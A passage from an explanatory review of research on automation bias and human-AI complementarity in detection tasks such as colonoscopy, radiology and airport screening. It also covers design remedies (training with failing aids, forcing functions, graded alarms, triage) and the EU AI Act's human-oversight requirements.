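The inexperienced doctors did better with the software but returned to their old level when it was removed. The raw figure of 36.3% afterwards was raised by differences in the patients, who were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, so there were more polyps to find. After adjusting for such differences, the odds ratio was 1.03. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the software, but found neither learning nor deskilling.

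For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the software was gone was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Budzyń's 0.69 lies outside that range, so an equally large loss is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. These doctors had not found more polyps with the software either. They may have paid little attention to it and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

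The inexperienced doctors' result is also ambiguous. On average, the last phase came well over a year after the first, and doctors at that stage would normally be expected to improve with practice. If the software had held back some of that improvement, the figures would look much the same. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Like Budzyń's study, this one had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

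Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally, the opposite of deskilling. But the study used past records from only six doctors. In Norway, individual doctors' detection rates before AI ranged from 12% to 46%, so a difference between two such small groups may mostly reflect which doctors were in each.

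The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is thus a single worrying result, which the study closest to a replication did not reproduce. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on AI in bowel-cancer screening, also advises caution about the drop in detection, but accepts that the software may change how doctors work.

Even if the whole drop was real, a clinic could still be better off with AI. Suppose the software raises the adenoma detection rate by nine percentage points when it is on, as in the less favourable of the two trials, and lowers it by six when it is off. The clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall if its doctors used the software in over 40% of colonoscopies. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had come to rely on the software and then had to work without it, for example during a breakdown or after moving to a hospital that had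 not bought it.

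## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

*Augmentation* means that a person does better with a machine than without it. *Complementarity*, or synergy, requires the pair to outperform the better of the two working alone. The baggage experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity, since participants did better with the aid than without it but worse than the aid by itself. A hospital that will keep its radiologists in any case may care only about augmentation. If it is deciding whether a person should check the machine's results at all, it needs to know about complementarity.

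### The average pair falls short

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 74 studies, covering tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

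A likely reason is that a person who is better than the AI can mostly trust their own judgement and occasionally take its advice, whereas a person who is worse has to defer to it nearly always and still recognise the few cases in which it is wrong.

The poor average reflects the difficulty people have in combining human and machine judgements themselves. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a statistical formula combines judgements that people and AI made independently, as Gandomkar's software did with radiologists' first impressions.

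### Little chance to learn

Berger and colleagues suspected that the experiments had given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 studies and found that they typically had a single session with no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten studies had a condition in which participants learned the correct answers. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a participant in a typical study sees about three mistakes and never finds out which answers were wrong.

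The reanalysis measures synergy as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance between the pair and its better member, in standard deviations. Positive values mean the pair did better. Brackets give 95% credible intervals.

| | No feedback on answers | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

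When people got no feedback, explanations were associated with clearly worse results. An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, and someone who never learns the outcome cannot discover that the advice was wrong. The positive estimates for feedback are much less certain, and the one for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 of the 370 results. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say the question needs experiments.

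Their criticism also applies less to searches for rare targets than to most other work. Airport screeners and pipeline operators seldom learn what they missed, so an experiment without feedback may be similar to their jobs.

### Misses that overlap

Suppose a person and a sensor each miss 20 of 100 targets, and a target counts as found if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, they miss about four of the same targets and together find about 96. If they miss 15 of the same targets, they find only 85. The second detector adds about 16 targets in the first case and five in the second, although its own hit rate is 80% in both.

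The two hit rates alone don't show this overlap. A supervisor who assumes the two detectors miss targets independently would expect 4% of targets to get past both, but the true figure is 15%.

A person and a machine can also raise the same false alarms. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83%. If the AI repeats half of the doctor's false alarms, perhaps because both mistake the same harmless shadow for disease, two flags raise the probability to only about 9%. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would still put it at 83%.

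### How informative advice can do harm

*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of it, in which a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of cues. The *overlap* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten cues and the person has six of them, $\lambda$ is 0.6.

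The model describes each source by its *precision*, the inverse of the variance of its errors. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's own evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's. Let $S$ be the sum of all three. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right)$$

If the evidence were independent, the error would be just $1/S$. The second term in the brackets is the penalty for overlap, part of which comes from counting the shared cues twice. The table applies the model with $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ set to 1 and an overlap of two thirds, and lower numbers are better.

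| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weakest AI makes the person perform slightly worse, even though its advice contains new information that would help someone who used it properly. With the middle AI, the pair does better than either alone despite the neglect. The strongest AI does better alone than with the person, because the person's double counting now reduces the pair's performance more than their own evidence improves it.

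In this model, the AI's advice always helps the person when the overlap is below one half, however weak the AI is. Above one half, the AI helps only once its precision reaches $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$. At a still higher overlap, 0.75 in this example, the pair is never the best choice.

More training on the same kind of data would make the AI more precise but leave the overlap roughly unchanged, because the AI would pick up familiar and unfamiliar cues in about the same proportion as before. A new type of sensor could reduce the overlap.

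*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the same neglect among 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average. They helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve diagnoses on average.

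The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving advice too little weight cannot by itself make a person do worse than they would without it, but treating the advice as independent when it isn't can. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to both together. They measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, and the AI dates from 2019. A current program would probably be more precise, which could make its advice more useful but would also strengthen the case for using it alone.

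### Counting good and bad overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) take a different approach in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They make no assumptions about how people weigh evidence, and only count who was right before and after the advice. Suppose a person never departs from an answer on which they and the AI agree. The pair can then differ from the AI only when the person overrules it, and from the unaided person only when the person switches to the AI's answer:

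$$\text{pair} - \text{AI} = \text{correct overrides} - \text{wrong overrides}$$

$$\text{pair} - \text{person} = \text{correct switches} - \text{wrong switches}$$

A person and a machine together do better than either alone only if both differences are positive. If people sometimes abandon an answer that they and the machine both gave, each equation needs a correction for how often doing so helps or hurts. The equations are true by definition, so no experiment could refute them, but they are useful for showing where a pair loses accuracy.

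Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of medical data. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last three columns below are calculated from the counts they published.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Both wrong at first (expected if independent) | Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice |
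|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 5% (5%) | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 20% (12%) | 59% | 14% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 5% (5%) | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 7% (4%) | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 10% (4%) | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 5% (3%) | 66% | 22% |
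| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 13% (6%) | 23% | 36% |

All seven show augmentation, but only the spinal X-rays, the colitis videos and the colorectal lesions show complementarity. Clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in those three cases and less accurate in the other four, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The counts suggest a different problem, because clinicians in those studies often overruled the AI and were wrong more often than right when they did. They gave up a correct answer after wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time, but kept a wrong answer after correct advice 59% to 84% of the time. For the knee scans, the clinician or the AI had the right answer in 95% of cases, but the final decisions were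 right in only 77%.

Correlation neglect does not explain this pattern well either. A person in Amin's model knows exactly how accurate the AI is and gives its advice full weight, whereas these clinicians gave it too little. The overlap in errors also does not separate successes from failures. The clinicians and the AI made nearly independent errors on the knee scans and still fell short, while for colorectal lesions they shared twice as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent, and did well. In the model, weak advice can also do harm, which happened in none of the seven studies. These results are not a strict test, however, because shared errors are not the same as shared cues, and nobody measured which cues the clinicians used.

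Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble a real program's. The spinal X-ray study, which had the largest gain, contributes only 288 answers, though seven doctors reading 12 images once each would have given only 84. Clinicians also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

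In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied who follows wrong advice. Their participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

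Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they found that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. The public's switching did not depend significantly on either factor.

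The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of these rounds. That figure is misleading. The cadets had 516 such rounds, and random assignment should have made the advice correct in about half of them, or 258. The paper counts 229 of those as rejections, or 89%. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these rounds they presumably already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

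If people's first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, the cadets would have disagreed with correct advice about 59 times and then accepted it 29 times, or about half the time. Members of the public would have disagreed with it roughly 380 times and accepted it 78 times, or about one time in five. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as resisting bad advice. These estimates are rough because the rounds were harder than practice.

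Military training is only one possible explanation for the cadets' results. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, about the same as chance, which suggests that many of them did not understand the task or were not trying. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it cannot remove every such difference between the groups.

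### A little experience with AI

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with the same design, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults. In *Bending the automation bias curve*, they found that reliance on AI did not rise or fall steadily with people's experience of it. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. Automation bias would then be a particular risk for people who know something about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

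The expert end of that curve is hard to measure. The survey included two factual questions about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both correctly. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 did. When Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the young, university-educated part of the sample, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. But they used a test for a straight-line relationship, and such a test could easily miss a curve.

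A course that makes staff comfortable with an AI tool without showing them its mistakes could leave them at the riskiest point. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested a course.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

Checking is difficult even when the checker has the correct answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

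| Average distance from the fair mark, in points | Mark from a "colleague" | Mark from an "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label led teachers to correct less of a harsh error. Adjusted for differences between teachers, the effect was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient errors.

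Having a suggested mark at all mattered much more than whether it was attributed to a colleague or a machine. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would be three points off, and under either label the teachers' marks were still off by about half to two thirds of that on average. Some of the remaining gap may be deliberate, since several teachers wrote that they take a student's illness or home life into account. But people checking a colleague's work apparently need almost as much help as people checking a machine's.

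Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. Their evidence is confusing, because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The label's effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

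The teachers were marking a test rather than searching for a hidden target, and each saw only one piece of work. The most relevant result for detection is that the direction of a mistake affects whether people correct it. The pathologists described earlier readily corrected a program when it overstated a disease, but did so less reliably when it missed a cancer. An average error rate would hide this difference, so a test of human checking should report misses and false alarms separately.

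### Searches that these experiments leave out

In the experiments described here, participants sat at a screen and usually looked at the same image the machine had analysed, so their evidence and the machine's probably overlapped. None of the experiments involved a smell or required anyone to walk through a building or move a sensor. The residents who smelled oil near Marshall had evidence that Enbridge's software did not use, so the poor average from laboratory studies may understate how well people and machines can do together in cases like theirs. There is no comparable set of studies to show by how much.

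In some physical searches, complementarity has no clear meaning because researchers can't usefully score the person or the machine alone. A handheld mine detector finds nothing unless someone sweeps it, and a deminer without one can barely search. Researchers can instead compare operators, training courses or detectors, as the Army's evaluators did.

Short sessions also leave out the boredom of a night shift and the weeks in which people come to trust or ignore an alarm. The cadets in the experiment received wrong advice far more often than they would from any sensor good enough to use. When a machine fails only once a month, its operator has little reason to keep checking it and almost no practice at catching the failure.

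Most of these studies also score every mistake equally, which is unsuitable for rare and dangerous targets. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 buried objects and flags all ten mines and 100 pieces of scrap. It classifies 90% of the objects correctly. If an operator then dismisses 90 of the false alarms but also three of the mines, accuracy rises to 98.7%. The pair is more accurate than the detector alone, but it misses three mines that the detector had found.

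## Design choices that keep the operator judging

An operator who dismisses three real mines along with 90 pieces of scrap may have had poor training, an unhelpful display or a detector that raised too many false alarms, all of which an organisation can change. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly in short experiments with students or paid volunteers. Some helped people resist wrong advice, but often also slowed their work or led them to reject more good advice.

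### Practising with a machine that fails

People who have never seen an aid fail have little reason to check it, so trainers can make it fail on purpose. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated life-support system. Software raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while the others only heard that the software might fail.

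The participants who had experienced these misses later watched more closely for faults and made fewer omission errors. However, they checked the software's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. They had apparently learned that the alarm could miss a fault, but not that the diagnosis could be wrong. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a related experiment in which experiencing rare failures in training made people verify an aid's recommendations more thoroughly, though still not completely. Trainers should therefore include both missed faults and wrong advice.

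The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. These experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means eliminate, but reducing omission errors is still worthwhile. Operators have to practice with the alarms they will face at work, which Enbridge's simulator did not include. They probably also need to repeat the practice, since Hancock's mine detector operators lost some of their skill within a month.

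Operators can do some of their practice during the shift. Airports already insert images of fictional threats into X-ray scans, and they could have the detection software leave some of these unmarked to test whether screeners still look for themselves. Regular sessions with the aid switched off would also show early on whether operators are losing their skills.

### Warning people about errors

A warning is much cheaper than a training course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several versions of a warning with 175 students and then with two groups of about 200 to 250 online volunteers. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60:40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified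 25 more samples without the AI.

The table gives participants' error rates on samples with that split. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized groups.

| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
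| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, a second read the same fact stated in terms of accuracy, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The first two groups did not differ significantly from each other, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. Only the first group differed clearly from the third, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

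The general warning worked in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants still made far more errors on these samples than people without the AI. Across all 60 samples, they got about 6% wrong, compared with 3% for the unaided group.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was turned off, because the warned group's error rate no longer differed significantly from the unaided group's, while the unwarned group's did. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

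People may know how often a machine fails and still not recognise a failure when it happens. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI noticed mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first, the group that had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of the error rate but also made the most errors.

People could easily do the task without an AI, so these results may not apply to reading a difficult mammogram. The warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. They are worth including because they have almost no downside, but an organisation shouldn't rely on them.

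### Deciding first, waiting or asking

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. Doctors and pilots already use checklists and deliberate pauses for this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions for AI advice. In the first, people decided before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their decision. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the answer. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

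The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it missed the main source of carbohydrate. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing functions |
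|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hospital should make its radiologists decide first or just make them wait.

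Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Judging by the averages, people under forcing were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. If those rates held for a better AI, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI's error rate fell below about 20%. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, and it counts all mistakes equally. An organisation that fears a missed bomb more than a needless search might accept lower overall accuracy to catch more of the bombs the machine misses.

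Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a manager who chooses the display staff like best may lead them into errors. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased the share of completely correct answers, which included the best replacement, only among people who enjoy mental effort. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, which reviews this research, too much disruption can overload people and make their performance worse.

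Unlike waiting, deciding first leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the machine's answer. A supervisor can use this record to measure the person's own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and software can combine the person's independent judgement with the machine's. But people may cling to their first answer. The clinicians in Campagner's seven datasets all decided first, and in most of those studies they usually kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. People who decide first must also examine every item in full, which uses up much of the time an aid might save.

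### Explanations and evidence

An explanation should help people see when a machine's reasoning is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom examine each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Their experiment can't show how much harm the explanations did, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it varied what people saw. Volunteers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. The researchers tested ten forms of assistance, with different combinations of this information, on the sentences the AI was least confident about.

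Volunteers relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They still had to decide what the evidence meant, so they could benefit from the AI's search without adopting its conclusion.

But as volunteers got better with practice, the quotations stopped helping them, and the forms that included the AI's conclusions made them less accurate. A display that helps a trainee may therefore hinder the same person once they have more experience.

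Designers can make a detector show the operator evidence, such as a pressure trace or an enlarged part of an X-ray, instead of a verdict. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research that found automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. Reading evidence presumably takes longer than reading a verdict, so this approach is less suitable when the operator has only a few seconds.

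### Graded alarms

A simple alarm doesn't show how strong the evidence is, but a graded alarm can, because it has two thresholds instead of one. The sensor on the inspection line described at the start could use both its original threshold and the higher one, giving an amber alarm between them and a red alarm above the higher one.

| Alarm | Real targets | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
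|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | about 100 | 6.5% |
| Amber | 2 | about 400 | 0.5% |

An inspector with little time could search the red items thoroughly and the amber ones more briefly. But staff may come to treat amber as harmless, and would then miss two of the nine targets the sensor had found.

People adjust to how reliable an alarm is. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people looked for additional information more often when the automation performed worse. He then had participants look for threats in images while keeping a moving target on track. Those told how likely the alarms were to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

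The evidence on showing operators the aid's confidence is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues list a lack of feedback about that confidence among the conditions that worsen automation bias, but Jain's volunteers relied too much on displays that included confidence scores. In Buçinca's experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. A score is probably most useful when it leads to a specific action, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where a high risk score brought in a second radiologist.

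### Showing the evidence against an alarm or a dismissal

A display can also present reasons to doubt a conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues propose *reflection machines*, which prompt people to examine the reasons for a decision, and *defeaters*, which present information that undermines the machine's recommendation. Their proposal is a philosophical argument and still needs testing with operators.

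*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* appears to say that Buçinca's experiment showed people rely less on an AI when they have to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. But none of the experiment's three forcing designs asked people to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that such prompts work.

At Marshall, a prompt of this kind could have appeared whenever an analyst blamed an alarm on column separation. It might have listed the flat land, the zero pressure and the absence of earlier bubble alarms there. The staff had largely overlooked available evidence, which is close to weak automation bias and which a prompt has a good chance of correcting. Someone who already knows the contrary evidence and still trusts the machine will probably ignore a reminder.

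A prompt can show only the evidence the system has, so if every sensor misses a target, the prompt will have no counter-evidence to show. The prompt would also have to appear rarely, because an operator who sees the same three objections beside 50 false alarms will soon stop reading them.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

An alarm is worth raising if the expected harm of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a needless check. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is a target, $C_m$ the harm of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The system should raise an alarm when $pC_m > (1-p)C_f$, or

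$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should report anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a target. On the inspection line, the lower threshold finds two more targets than the higher one but adds about 400 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than about 200 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that people respond to alarms the same way at either threshold, but experiments show that they don't. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with an aid that warned of collisions. Some versions of the aid mostly missed collisions, while others mostly raised false alarms. The researchers measured *compliance*, or going along with an alarm, and *reliance*, or going along with silence. One of the researchers, Yamani (2025), uses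 a smoke detector as an example in a talk, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. Leaving the building when the detector sounds is compliance, and staying inside when it is silent is reliance.

Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions, and relied more on the one that tended to raise false alarms. Dixon and Wickens had earlier proposed the same links, between false alarms and compliance and between misses and reliance, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. False alarms therefore mainly affect how people respond when an aid sounds an alarm, and misses mainly affect how they respond when it stays silent.

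Jackson and colleagues found that false alarms and misses reduced trust by a similar amount. An older thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), found that false alarms reduce trust more than misses. The results may differ because Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, whereas a false alarm normally attracts more attention than a miss.

The effect on compliance can change which threshold is better. Inspectors who checked every alarm would find seven targets at the higher threshold and nine at the lower one. But if they checked fewer than 78% of the alarms at the lower threshold, chosen without regard to which were real, they would find fewer than seven targets on average.

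When a sensor tends to miss targets, people need to keep searching even when it is silent. The experiment suggests that they will, but its aids had an error rate of about 30%, which Yamani calls unrealistically high. Participants could also notice the misses, which people searching for rare targets often can't. On the inspection line, silence is correct more than 99.9% of the time, so inspectors get almost no experience that would teach them to doubt it.

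A designer should ask what the person can detect without the machine. A higher alarm threshold is more acceptable for a gas monitor in a staffed building, where people may smell what it misses, than for a mine detector, whose operator has few other cues. If people can't find the target unaided, the threshold has to be low, and the organisation needs enough staff to check the alarms.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

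Triage spares people the cases that a machine handles well. The olive oil scheme worked this way, and Jain and colleagues tested the same idea with their fact-checker. They ran the AI 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed on a verdict. If 62% or fewer agreed, people judged the sentence instead, and their majority verdict counted.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
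|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with 280 uncertain sentences sent to people | 89.3% |
| Same, but people also saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

With triage, people and the AI together did better than either alone, even though people did worse than the AI overall. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Judging by the totals, the evidence raised people's accuracy on these sentences to about 85%.

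The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the cut-offs that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. People also judged each sentence several times, which would be expensive for an airport or a hospital.

At 91.3% accuracy, the scheme got about 167 sentences wrong. Roughly 125 of these were among the 1,638 that the AI classified alone, so nobody had a chance to correct them. The olive oil scheme had the same weakness. When the target is rare, the worst error is for the machine to classify it as harmless with high confidence. An organisation can estimate how often this happens by also sending people a random sample of the high-confidence cases, without telling them which ones those are.

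If triage sends people only the uncertain cases, a larger share of the cases they see will contain targets, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. But people will also stop seeing ordinary cases and may forget what a harmless item looks like.

### Reporting a suspicion that no sensor supports

The remedies so far mostly start with the machine's output. But a person may also notice a smell, or feel that something is wrong, when no instrument has raised an alarm. Kahn and colleagues, who compared the Patriot and Aegis missile systems, trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. Organisations often lose a person's suspicion because there is nowhere to send it. The Enbridge night operator's unease and the Marshall residents' calls were both lost this way.

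An organisation could give operators a button or a phone number for reporting suspicions. The report should go to someone who can send a person to look, and the operator shouldn't have to name a cause. The report should record what the operator noticed, where and when, before anyone adds what the instruments show. If a sensor hasn't raised an alarm, the organisation can then lower the report's priority, but only as far as the sensor's hit rate at that place justifies.

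Letting operators report vague worries need not produce too many reports. The Mayo Clinic nurses who recorded worry scores flagged a possible deterioration in only 1.6% of patient-shifts, and they were usually right. A pipeline crew or a baggage team might do worse, because nurses know their patients well. The study did not measure whether acting on the nurses' worry saved lives.

The channel also needs a rule for responding to reports, since often no one came to the bedside even when the nurses were most worried. One report might lead to a second reading or a phone call, and two independent reports to an inspection. Staff should hear what the inspection found, so they can learn which of their suspicions to trust. Recording the outcomes would also let the organisation calculate a false-alarm rate.

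### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these measures. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026).

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording of the main requirements. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

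- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

For systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX quotes an additional rule that nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate. If "separately" means that neither person knows the other's verdict, the second check is independent of the first, although both people know which match the machine proposed.

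The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws.

Knowing about a bias may not remove it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, warned participants followed the AI's mistakes almost as often as unwarned ones. One expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. A provider can put a warning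 on the screen, but the hospital or airport decides how many cases each person has to check in an hour.

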